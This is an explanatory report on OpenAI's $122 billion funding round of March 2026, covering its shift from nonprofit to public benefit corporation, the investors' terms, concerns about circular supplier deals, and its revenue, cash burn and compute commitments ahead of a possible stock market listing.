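# OpenAI's $122 billion funding round of March 2026 and its plans for a stock market listing

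## How did OpenAI come to depend on outside investors?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco whose main product is the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) announced that it closed a $122 billion sale of shares to chosen investors on 31 March 2026, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. In the following months it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its income comes from ChatGPT, which most people use for free and some pay for by subscription; from developers who pay to build its models into their own software; and from tools such as Codex, which writes code.

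OpenAI began as a nonprofit research company with nothing to sell. In its founding statement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) reasoned that researchers "free from financial obligations" could concentrate on doing good. The co-chairs were Sam Altman, now chief executive, and Elon Musk, who later sued the company. They and a handful of other donors, including Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, pledged $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years because they thought progress would depend more on good ideas than on big computers.

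OpenAI's founders changed their minds about how much computing power they would need. In a post arguing for a new corporate structure, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. Amazon had also given $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts, and Microsoft and Google at least $50 million each. Together, the cash and computing support came to roughly a quarter of the original pledge. By 2019 the company estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had an interest in making donations look inadequate when it wrote the post, but its estimate was more than seventy times the cash it had received, so there is little doubt that donations fell short.

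In March 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, set up a for-profit company under its control, which OpenAI (2019) called "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which each investor negotiated in advance, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors' cap was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $1 million could take out at most $100 million. Investors also agreed in writing that the company's mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. On these terms OpenAI raised a little over $100 million, and then $1 billion from Microsoft, before the end of 2019.

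Relying on investors soon led OpenAI to build commercial products. In the 2019 announcement, it had promised to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". A year later, by its own account, it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more money, so it built its first product. ChatGPT followed in 2022. By the end of 2024, more than 300 million people were using it every week, and OpenAI said publicly that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined.

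### How a private company sells shares

A company that needs money can borrow it or sell equity, meaning part-ownership. In a private round, it sells new shares to investors of its choosing, without a stock market listing. US law lets it do this without registering the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, if it qualifies for an exemption, according to the SEC's glossary (2024). The company and the investors set the price by negotiating what the company is worth just before the money arrives, which Holloway's guide for founders, *Pre-Money and Post-Money Valuation*, calls the pre-money valuation. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money.

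Suppose a company has 80 shares, which its owners and a new investor agree are worth $80 in total. The company issues 20 new shares and sells them to the investor for $20. Its valuation is $80 before the investment (pre-money) and $100 after it (post-money), and the investor owns 20% of the company. A founder with 40 shares owned half the company before the sale and owns 40% after it. This fall in percentage is called dilution. The founder loses no money on the day, since the 40 shares are still worth $40, but has a smaller claim on whatever the company earns later. The $100 valuation should be treated with some caution because it is calculated from the $20 one buyer paid for a fifth of the company, and nobody has offered $100 for the whole.

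Annualised revenue is one month's revenue times twelve. A company that took in $2 last month has annualised revenue of $24, though it may never have earned that much in a year. Young companies like the measure because it captures recent growth, but it is reliable only if the latest month is a fair guide to the next eleven.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. The company has to register the sale, usually on Form S-1, and from then on must publish quarterly and annual accounts. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* notes that existing shareholders can also sell some of their own shares in an IPO, and that the proceeds go to them rather than to the company. Private sales work the same way, and OpenAI has recently had both sales that raised money for the company and sales that paid existing shareholders.

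### The rounds before 2026

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, according to its *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024). The venture capital firm Thrive Capital led the round. Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank also invested, according to O'Brien (2024) in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding*. Six months later, OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) announced $40 billion more, with SoftBank as the main backer. In October 2025 current and former employees sold shares of their own. The sale price made OpenAI the world's most valuable startup, according to Ghaffary (2025) in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*.

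| Date | Deal | Amount | Valuation | Who received the money | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Private round | $6.6 billion | $157 billion, post-money | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| March 2025 (announced) | Private round | $40 billion | $300 billion, post-money | OpenAI, in parts, by December 2025 | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Employee share sale | About $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Current and former staff | Ghaffary |

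The two figures of $6.6 billion are a coincidence. The first paid for research and computing; none of the second reached the company.

When the March 2025 round closed, Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI's valuation had almost doubled since October 2024. Part of the increase was the new cash. Before that cash was added, the company was valued at $260 billion, about two thirds more than six months earlier. The new investors were to get a little over 13% of the company for their $40 billion, compared with about 4% for the October 2024 investors.

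The employee sale is weaker evidence of demand than a funding round would be, because the supply was so restricted. Investors could not sell, as Fortune (2025) had reported in August, and staff needed two years of service to qualify. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025) put the amount on offer at up to $10.3 billion, of which staff chose to sell about two thirds. Employees reportedly saw the shortfall as a sign of confidence. Private deals made around the same time could also use different valuations. That summer SoftBank completed a separate $1 billion purchase of employee shares at the older $300 billion valuation, because the talks had started before anyone was discussing $500 billion.

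### The 2025 reorganisation

By December 2024 the capped-profit structure had become an obstacle. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back the company but at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a contract under which SoftBank would pay $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion more in December, with co-investors taking up to $10 billion of the total. If OpenAI had not completed a legal reorganisation to replace its old system of claims on profit by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances by early 2026, the second payment would fall by up to $20 billion, to $10 billion. The contract also provided for a listing. Once the reorganisation was complete, SoftBank's stake could become preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary shares if the company is sold or wound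 up. In an IPO, those preferred shares would automatically convert into ordinary shares.

OpenAI's first plan was to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would keep a block of shares and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, objected. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and OpenAI dropped that part after the two offices pressed it to.

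The restructuring that OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025, described in its *Our structure*, keeps the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. It alone has the special voting rights this requires, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake, which was 26% at the outset. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

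Delaware attached conditions about safety. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

People disagree about how much this control matters in practice. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it "is illusory", because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. That slightly overstates the case, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, though he was back within days. But Weissman's worry has some basis, because the two boards overlap. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the corporation's board at the start, and OpenAI had promised to move only one of them off it within a year, so most of the people meant to overrule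 the company's directors are company directors themselves. The Foundation also has money at stake. Its holding was worth about $130 billion, and Taylor (2025), the board's chair, pointed out in *Built to benefit everyone* that it becomes worth more as the company succeeds.

For a stock market listing, the important change was that all owners now hold the same type of ordinary stock and gain in proportion to what they own. Shares traded on an exchange need to be interchangeable. Claims with profit caps that each investor had negotiated separately would have been very hard to trade that way, and the public would have had little reason to buy stock with capped gains. Microsoft also made concessions. Fortune (2025) reported that the same deal removed long-standing restrictions on OpenAI's ability to raise capital. Anyone who bought shares in an IPO would still have no say in choosing the directors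 as long as the Foundation kept that right.

### "The most likely path"

On the livestream where OpenAI (2025) presented the new structure, Altman said the company had committed to pay about $1.4 trillion for computing capacity over many years. A viewer later asked whether OpenAI still planned to go public. Altman replied that there was no specific plan or date, but that an IPO was "the most likely path for us given the capital needs that we'll have", and also mentioned the company's size. He added that it was not "a top of mind thing" at the time.

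Within two days, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some of them said OpenAI might file with regulators as early as the second half of 2026, and that early talks were about raising at least $60 billion. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had reportedly told associates to expect a listing in 2027, while some advisers thought late 2026 was possible. A spokesperson said an IPO was "not our focus". These accounts can all be true, since a company can prepare for a listing long before it decides on one. Reuters' sources also expected losses to grow and annualised revenue to reach about $20 billion by the end of the year, a rate at which $1.4 trillion equals 70 years of revenue.

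Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson estimated in Axios' *OpenAI's future IPO frenzy* (2025) that OpenAI would need hundreds of billions of dollars over the next few years, and that much of it would have to be borrowed rather than raised by selling shares.

Altman gave a second reason in December. Fortune reported that he told an interviewer he was "0%" excited about running a public company, but that OpenAI needed "lots of capital" and would at some point "cross all of the shareholder limits". He was presumably referring to a US rule that makes a private company start publishing accounts once a class of its shares has 2,000 registered holders, or 500 who do not meet the wealth or expertise tests for private investing. The rule does not require a listing, but a company that must publish accounts anyway has one less reason to stay private.

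After its condition was met, SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025. According to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), this payment completed the March 2025 round at $41 billion, slightly more than planned, and brought SoftBank's stake in OpenAI to about 11%.

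## Who put up the $122 billion, and on what terms?

On 27 February 2026, two months after SoftBank finished paying for its previous investment, OpenAI announced that three companies had agreed to invest $110 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each. GeekWire gave the pre-money valuation as $730 billion, 46% above the valuation at which OpenAI's staff had sold shares in October. Amazon's part had grown especially fast. In mid-December, *Experts say Amazon is playing the long game* (Roytburg, 2025) described a potential $10 billion deal.

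The round closed at $122 billion on 31 March. SoftBank co-led it with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, the private equity firm TPG and accounts advised by the fund manager T. Rowe Price. BlackRock, Blackstone, Sequoia Capital, Thrive Capital and Singapore's Temasek also bought shares, according to Quartz's *OpenAI just closed the biggest funding round in Silicon Valley history* (2026). Microsoft had stayed out in February but joined before the close. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026) noted that Microsoft did not disclose how much it invested. Amazon was by far the largest investor but not a lead. Lead investors usually negotiate terms for the whole group, and Amazon had negotiated an unusual arrangement of its own.

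### What the new investors bought

The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it, so investors got about 14% of the company for their $122 billion. Investors in the March 2025 round got almost as large a share for $40 billion, a third of the price. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank account for $110 billion of the total, or 90%, and other investors for the remaining $12 billion.

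SoftBank's stake supports these figures. It owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. The new shares dilute that to a little over 9%, and its new $30 billion buys another 3.5%, for a total of about 13%. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives the same expected stake. An owner who bought no new shares would see its percentage fall by about a seventh, so the OpenAI Foundation's 26% would become roughly 22% if nothing else changed.

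Amazon's contract also shows the price of a share, because Amazon agreed to buy 50,895,254 shares for just under $35 billion, or about $687.69 each. At that price, an $852 billion company has about 1.24 billion shares. But Amazon and SoftBank were buying preferred shares, which are worth more than ordinary shares because they carry a prior claim. The $852 billion valuation applies the preferred price to every share, including employees' ordinary ones, so it is probably a little too high.

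OpenAI also increased a revolving credit facility to about $4.7 billion when it closed the round. It can borrow up to that limit, repay, and borrow again. The lenders include JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. The facility is separate from the $122 billion, and OpenAI had not borrowed from it at the time.

### Shares for individuals

For the first time, OpenAI let individuals invest, through their banks. Quartz reported that they put in more than $3 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026) gave the total as "almost" $3 billion. Either amount is about 2.5% of the round.

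The Next Web called these buyers retail investors, which normally means the general public. The term is probably too broad here, because private investing has wealth and expertise tests, so the banks were presumably selling to their richer clients.

People who could not pass those tests could invest indirectly. OpenAI said that several exchange-traded funds run by ARK Investment Management would include its shares. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in such funds, because they trade on a stock exchange. But OpenAI is only one of the companies in each fund, and the buyer can't choose how large that holding is.

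The Next Web saw the sale to individuals as preparation for an IPO, because it gave small shareholders a stake in the listing's success. This seems right, since OpenAI hardly needed $3 billion from bank customers when Amazon alone was offering $50 billion.

### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

OpenAI described the $122 billion as committed capital, meaning money that investors have agreed to provide, some of it later or only if stated conditions are met. Amazon's $50 billion shows how much that qualification can matter. It had to pay $15 billion on 31 March, subject to routine closing conditions. The other $35 billion came under a separate contract, whose main terms appear in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026):

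- Amazon could buy some or all of the shares at any time, if it chose to.
- It had to buy all the remaining shares once OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States.
- The commitment would lapse if Amazon had not invested the full amount by 31 December 2028.

Amazon's contract, *Equity Commitment* (2026), fixed the price at the same $687.69 a share, even if Amazon bought after a listing. Amazon could choose whether to buy while it waited, but had to buy if OpenAI listed. If OpenAI had gone public at $1,000 a share, Amazon's shares would have been worth 45% more than it paid for them. At a listing price of $500, Amazon would still have had to pay $687.69, though the contract gave its unbought shares any protection against later, cheaper share sales that other shares of the same class had.

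If OpenAI went public, it would normally have received Amazon's $35 billion before its shares started trading. OpenAI had to notify Amazon after filing confidentially with the SEC and at least six weeks before it expected to list. Amazon then had to pay four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI published its S-1, whichever came later. This gave OpenAI a reason to list that had little to do with public demand for its shares.

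Nobody outside the two companies knows what the milestone was, because Amazon blacked out the definition in the public copy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) called it technological. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, identified it as artificial general intelligence. In February, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That clearly excludes a deal that ends at AGI, but it may not exclude one that releases money at AGI, so I would leave the question open.

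Amazon also did not have to pay if OpenAI was bankrupt or had agreed to sell itself, if regulators had not approved the purchase, or if certain "Specified Events" had occurred, which the public copy does not define either. The $35 billion commitment would end if the two companies' collaboration agreement, signed the same day, ended first.

Amazon paid without waiting for a listing. Its first-quarter report, quoted by Calcbench, listed the first $15 billion as invested and the other $35 billion as still to come. By its next report, on 31 July, Amazon had paid the rest, with $13.7 billion between April and June and $21.3 billion in July, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. Drecksler (2026) pointed out in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* that Amazon did not say whether a milestone had released the money.

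The best available explanation is a Financial Times report, which the Chinese journalist 张 summarised in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. According to the report, OpenAI had met neither condition, and Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had reportedly considered suing over the Amazon partnership, which it thought might breach its rights. If that is correct, a dispute between suppliers held up the money, and neither the IPO nor any advance in AI had much to do with its release.

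The early payment removed one of OpenAI's incentives to go public, since a listing would no longer release any money from Amazon. It also left Amazon with a stake that the Financial Times put at about 5%, although dividing $50 billion by $852 billion gives nearly 6%. Amazon's shares will become ordinary shares in an IPO, and Amazon expects a lock-up period afterwards, when existing holders may not sell.

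### SoftBank's borrowed money

SoftBank agreed to pay in three tranches of $10 billion each, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026. The payments did not depend on OpenAI reaching a technological milestone, and all three used a fixed pre-money valuation of $730 billion. A listing could have brought the later payments forward.

SoftBank did not have the cash on hand. In late March it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). A bridge loan is temporary borrowing that a company expects to replace with longer-term financing. SoftBank drew $10 billion on the day it made the April payment, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and did the same in July, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment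 (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

By September SoftBank Group was replacing the loan. Its *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) announced that it would repay the outstanding $25.9 billion on 15 September. SoftBank then sold $11.1 billion of bonds to fund the October tranche. Gulf Times' *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026) called this the largest sale on record of high-yield corporate bonds, which pay more interest because lenders see a greater risk of default. The dollar bonds, $10 billion of the total, pay 8.625% to 9.75%. In 2021 SoftBank borrowed in dollars and euros at 2.125% to 5.25%.

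The interest on those dollar bonds comes to about $940 million a year. SoftBank owes all of it, because OpenAI received the money as an equity investment, which it never has to repay. SoftBank needs its OpenAI shares to rise in value, or at least to be easy to sell or borrow against, while it keeps paying interest in cash. It had already taken out loans backed by its holdings in OpenAI and the chip designer Arm.

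Mark Chapman of the research firm CreditSights calculated that these two holdings made up three quarters of SoftBank's assets by value, and wrote that the risks to its lenders had increased. The annual cost of insuring SoftBank's debt against default had risen since June from about 2.8% of the amount insured to more than 4%. Makiko Yoshimura of the rating agency S&P was less worried, citing the strength of Arm's share price. SoftBank paid OpenAI the last $10 billion on 1 October. It reported in its November results that it had repaid the bridge loans and cancelled the facility, according to *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), from the Chinese business site 每经网.

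### How much cash had arrived?

When the round closed, investors had yet to pay at least $55 billion, or 45%, of the $122 billion. Amazon had $35 billion left to pay and SoftBank had $20 billion. Nvidia may also have had money left to pay.

Nvidia's payments are harder to trace because its accounts combine OpenAI with its other investments. In its report for the quarter to 26 April, Nvidia (2026) recorded net additions of $17.9 billion to its holdings in all private companies. It cannot have paid OpenAI more than that unless it also sold other private stakes that quarter. Under the most generous assumption for every investor, OpenAI had received about $55 billion by late April, less than half of the $122 billion.

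Three months later, it was still unclear whether Nvidia had paid OpenAI in full. Nvidia (2026) reported that its net additions to its investments in private companies since January had reached $31 billion, so it could have done so only if it had put almost nothing into any other private company. It had also committed to invest another $25 billion in AI developers and other private businesses, $18 billion of it by the end of January 2027. Some of that may have been for OpenAI, but the commitments were "subject to certain contingencies", which Nvidia did not specify.

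| Investor | Committed | Confirmed payments by November 2026 | Dates | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $50 billion | $50 billion | $15 billion by 31 March, $13.7 billion in April to June, $21.3 billion in July | 钛媒体 |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October | 每经网 |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Nvidia |
| All others | $12 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Quartz |

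The confirmed payments add up to $80 billion, about two thirds of the round. The true figure is almost certainly higher. Funds and individuals usually pay when they buy, so most of the $12 billion had probably arrived by the close. Nvidia had very likely paid something too.

### What the suppliers sold to OpenAI

On the day Amazon agreed to invest, it also agreed to sell OpenAI more computing power. GeekWire reported that the companies expanded their existing $38 billion contract for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of capacity based on Trainium, the chip Amazon designed as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's. Two gigawatts is about the output of two large nuclear power plants.

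Amazon gained products to use and sell, as well as a customer. It announced that OpenAI would help develop customised models for its consumer applications. AWS also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents. The two companies are building a "stateful" service on AWS, in which agents remember earlier work. This matters because Microsoft kept exclusive rights to host "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, where each request stands alone. Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business in October 2025, in exchange for OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

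Nvidia's relationship with OpenAI also predates the round. In its results for the autumn of 2025, Nvidia highlighted a partnership under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of an OpenAI affiliate's lease and power payments at a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, and to pay if the affiliate defaults in certain ways. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. The first phase should open in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, and the guarantees will increase as each phase is finished. They end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating, which suggests that OpenAI's own promise to pay was not enough for the landlord or its lenders.

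SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is developing the Ohio campus. SoftBank therefore also has two ties to OpenAI, as a shareholder and as the parent of its future landlord. The three largest investors, who put up 90% of the round, all do business with the company they were valuing.

### Is the money going in a circle?

When OpenAI spends a dollar of Amazon's investment on renting Amazon's servers, Amazon gets the dollar back and records it as cloud revenue. Amazon has to spend some of that dollar on chips, buildings and electricity, but it keeps the OpenAI shares it bought. In effect, Amazon has exchanged computing for new shares in OpenAI.

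The money usually returns to Nvidia less directly. OpenAI pays a cloud company, which buys chips from Nvidia but also spends some of the money on land and power and keeps some as profit. The sales Nvidia does make are very profitable. In the quarter to July 2026 its gross margin was 75%, so a dollar of sales cost it about 25 cents to supply.

Critics call these deals circular. They worry that a supplier can make demand for its products look stronger than it is by giving customers the money to buy them. Other investors may then take the sales as independent evidence that AI is worth paying for. The day before OpenAI announced the $110 billion, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) noted that Nvidia had drawn criticism for investing in customers such as OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips.

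Investors have given a few replies. In January, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called OpenAI "one of the most consequential companies of our time" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet*, 2026). That may explain why he wants the shares, but not why Nvidia should invest in a customer. He made a better argument in August, when he announced Nvidia's results. He said that "compute is revenue", meaning that AI companies now earn money from the chips they use, and that demand no longer came from a single lab, as it had a year earlier (Nvidia (2026) does not name the lab). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told CNBC that the company's planned $200 billion of capital spending for the year already accounted for the OpenAI partnership.

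The size of Nvidia's business supports Huang. Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July, so even if OpenAI spent all of Nvidia's $30 billion on Nvidia chips, that would be less than a third of one quarter's sales. If OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and ordered the same chips, Nvidia has simply invested in a good customer; otherwise, it has in effect paid for some of its own sales. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done, but its repeated need for new capital makes me think that at least some of the purchases depended on Nvidia's investment.

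The Ohio guarantees are a bigger worry for Nvidia than its OpenAI shares. They are three and a half times as large as its investment, and Nvidia would have to pay just when the shares had lost most of their value and a major customer had stopped buying. However, the guarantees cover only part of the tenant's obligations and shrink over each 20-year lease. Amazon has a milder version of the same problem, because if OpenAI failed, Amazon would be left with worthless shares and 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity to fill. It has partly hedged by committing up to $33 billion to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic.

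The circularity also affects how reliable the $852 billion valuation is. A supplier can afford to pay more for shares than an ordinary investor can, because it also expects to profit from sales. Such shareholders may also like a high valuation because it can raise their reported income. SoftBank records changes in the value of its OpenAI stake as gains or losses every quarter, and Amazon added $12.3 billion to its first-quarter income by marking up part of its stake in Anthropic. But T. Rowe Price, BlackRock and the banks' clients also joined the round, and they had no chips or data centres to sell. Their participation is evidence that the price was not just a favour between business partners, although they and Microsoft together supplied only a tenth of the money.

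Revenue from customers who aren't also investors would settle the matter. OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month when the round closed, mostly from subscribers and businesses with no stake in it. The expansion of the AWS contract will cost it an average of just over $1 billion a month for eight years, and Amazon is only one of its suppliers.

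## Why was $122 billion not enough?

OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) attributes the figure to a July 2026 company presentation, citing the Financial Times. The presentation called this shortfall negative free cash flow, which is roughly the same as cash burn. The March round would cover 44% of this shortfall.

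OpenAI is private, so most of what the public knows about its finances comes from leaks and remarks to investors. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) warned that leaked figures from AI startups often use non-standard measures. One such measure caused a $20 billion misunderstanding about OpenAI's revenue in the autumn.

### Revenue, and the $70 billion that wasn't

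OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion a month when the March round closed, or $24 billion annualised. At the end of 2024 it was $1 billion a quarter, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026). The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports* gave an annualised figure of $25 billion for the end of February, which is the same allowing for rounding.

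OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, and almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. In August, Bloomberg and The Information put annualised revenue above $40 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it had risen by more than 20% in July, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*.

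The $40 billion was somewhat too high because it included revenue that OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to cloud customers. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) explains that these payments stopped around April, when the two companies changed their agreement.

On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had almost reached $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion. The higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using its rival Anthropic's accounting method. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales.

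The Information traced the $70 billion to one unnamed investor. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had told investors that annualised revenue grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September, and the investor calculated the total from that. Growth of 70% would produce about $50 billion from a starting figure of $29 billion, but reaching $70 billion would require a starting figure of about $41 billion. So the investor may have applied Friar's percentage to the $40 billion already reported in the press, even though that figure dated from mid-August and included the Microsoft money.

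On 9 October Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its annualised revenue to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, so by the company's own accounting it had not yet reached that rate.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | The Standard |
| End of February 2026 | $25 billion | The Standard |
| March 2026 | $24 billion | Constellation Research |
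| Mid-August 2026 | Over $40 billion, including revenue OpenAI no longer received | Dina |
| End of September 2026 | About $50 billion | Dina |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Forlini |

The forecast now looks very unlikely to come true. Annualised revenue did not grow in October or November, and at the end of November it was about 20% below OpenAI's internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarised. Annualised revenue would need to grow by 40% in December to reach $70 billion.

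Its forecast of $35 billion for 2026 is much safer. OpenAI brought in about $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, and three more months at November's rate would add $12.5 billion. It has told investors to expect about $105 billion in 2027, an average of $8.75 billion a month, which is more than twice November's rate. In February it was projecting over $280 billion for 2030, as Fortune (2026) reported.

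### Losses and cash burn

A company's loss can differ a lot from its cash burn. Paying staff in shares counts as an expense but uses no cash. Buying a chip uses cash immediately, but the company records the cost as an expense over the years it uses the chip.

OpenAI burned $8 billion in cash in 2025. In February 2026, while negotiating the round, it forecast that it would burn $25 billion that year. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* reported that the forecast had risen by 80%, to $45 billion. (*OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives a fuller account of that report.) OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which would leave about $41 billion for the other nine months, or nearly $14 billion a quarter.

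The best figures for OpenAI's operating losses come from documents the Wall Street Journal has seen. They give an "adjusted" loss, which leaves out pay in shares. Adding this loss to revenue gives OpenAI's costs, also without pay in shares.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
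| Costs, excluding pay in shares | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The Financial Times reported a larger third-quarter loss of $13.5 billion. Pay in shares explains the difference between the two newspapers' figures. It came to $2.6 billion that quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

The last row shows that revenue grew by 49% in the third quarter and costs by only 24%. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would break even on the adjusted measure after about four more quarters. But at November's rate, fourth-quarter revenue will be only 25% higher than in the third quarter. If costs kept growing by 24%, OpenAI would make almost no further progress toward breaking even.

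OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, down from $45 billion in 2026, but it plans to spend much more. If revenue arrives as cash in the year OpenAI earns it, total spending would be $80 billion in 2026 ($45 billion of burn plus $35 billion of revenue) and $145 billion in 2027 ($40 billion plus $105 billion). OpenAI is relying on customers to pay for the whole increase of about 80%.

### What the money buys

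Most of the money goes on computing power, which OpenAI uses mainly to train models and to run the finished models to answer users' requests. Training means running huge calculations over large amounts of data. The split in spending between training and answering requests is not public.

OpenAI has to pay for training before it knows what a model will earn. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September the company cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal safety tests. Some of the work on Astra may have helped with later models, but OpenAI could not sell Astra itself.

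The cost of answering requests rises with use, whether or not the user pays. In March, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers. By the autumn, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying users, according to 金融界. The paying share rose from about 6% to about 8%, but more than a billion people still use the service for free.

Pay in shares was about a tenth of all costs in the third quarter. It uses no cash but dilutes existing shareholders. OpenAI is also developing its own chip, code-named Jalapeno, and a consumer device. The chip might eventually make computing cheaper, but for now both projects increase the amount of cash OpenAI uses.

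### The compute commitments

OpenAI rents most of its computing capacity and has to reserve it years ahead because data centres take years to build. A compute commitment is a promise to buy or rent computing capacity in future years.

The headline total has changed several times. In October 2025 Altman put it at about $1.4 trillion over many years. Early in 2026 OpenAI told investors it would be about $600 billion by 2030. The Information later reported that OpenAI planned to spend roughly $750 billion by 2030, and Dina linked the July presentation to a compute figure of $856 billion, presumably for the same period.

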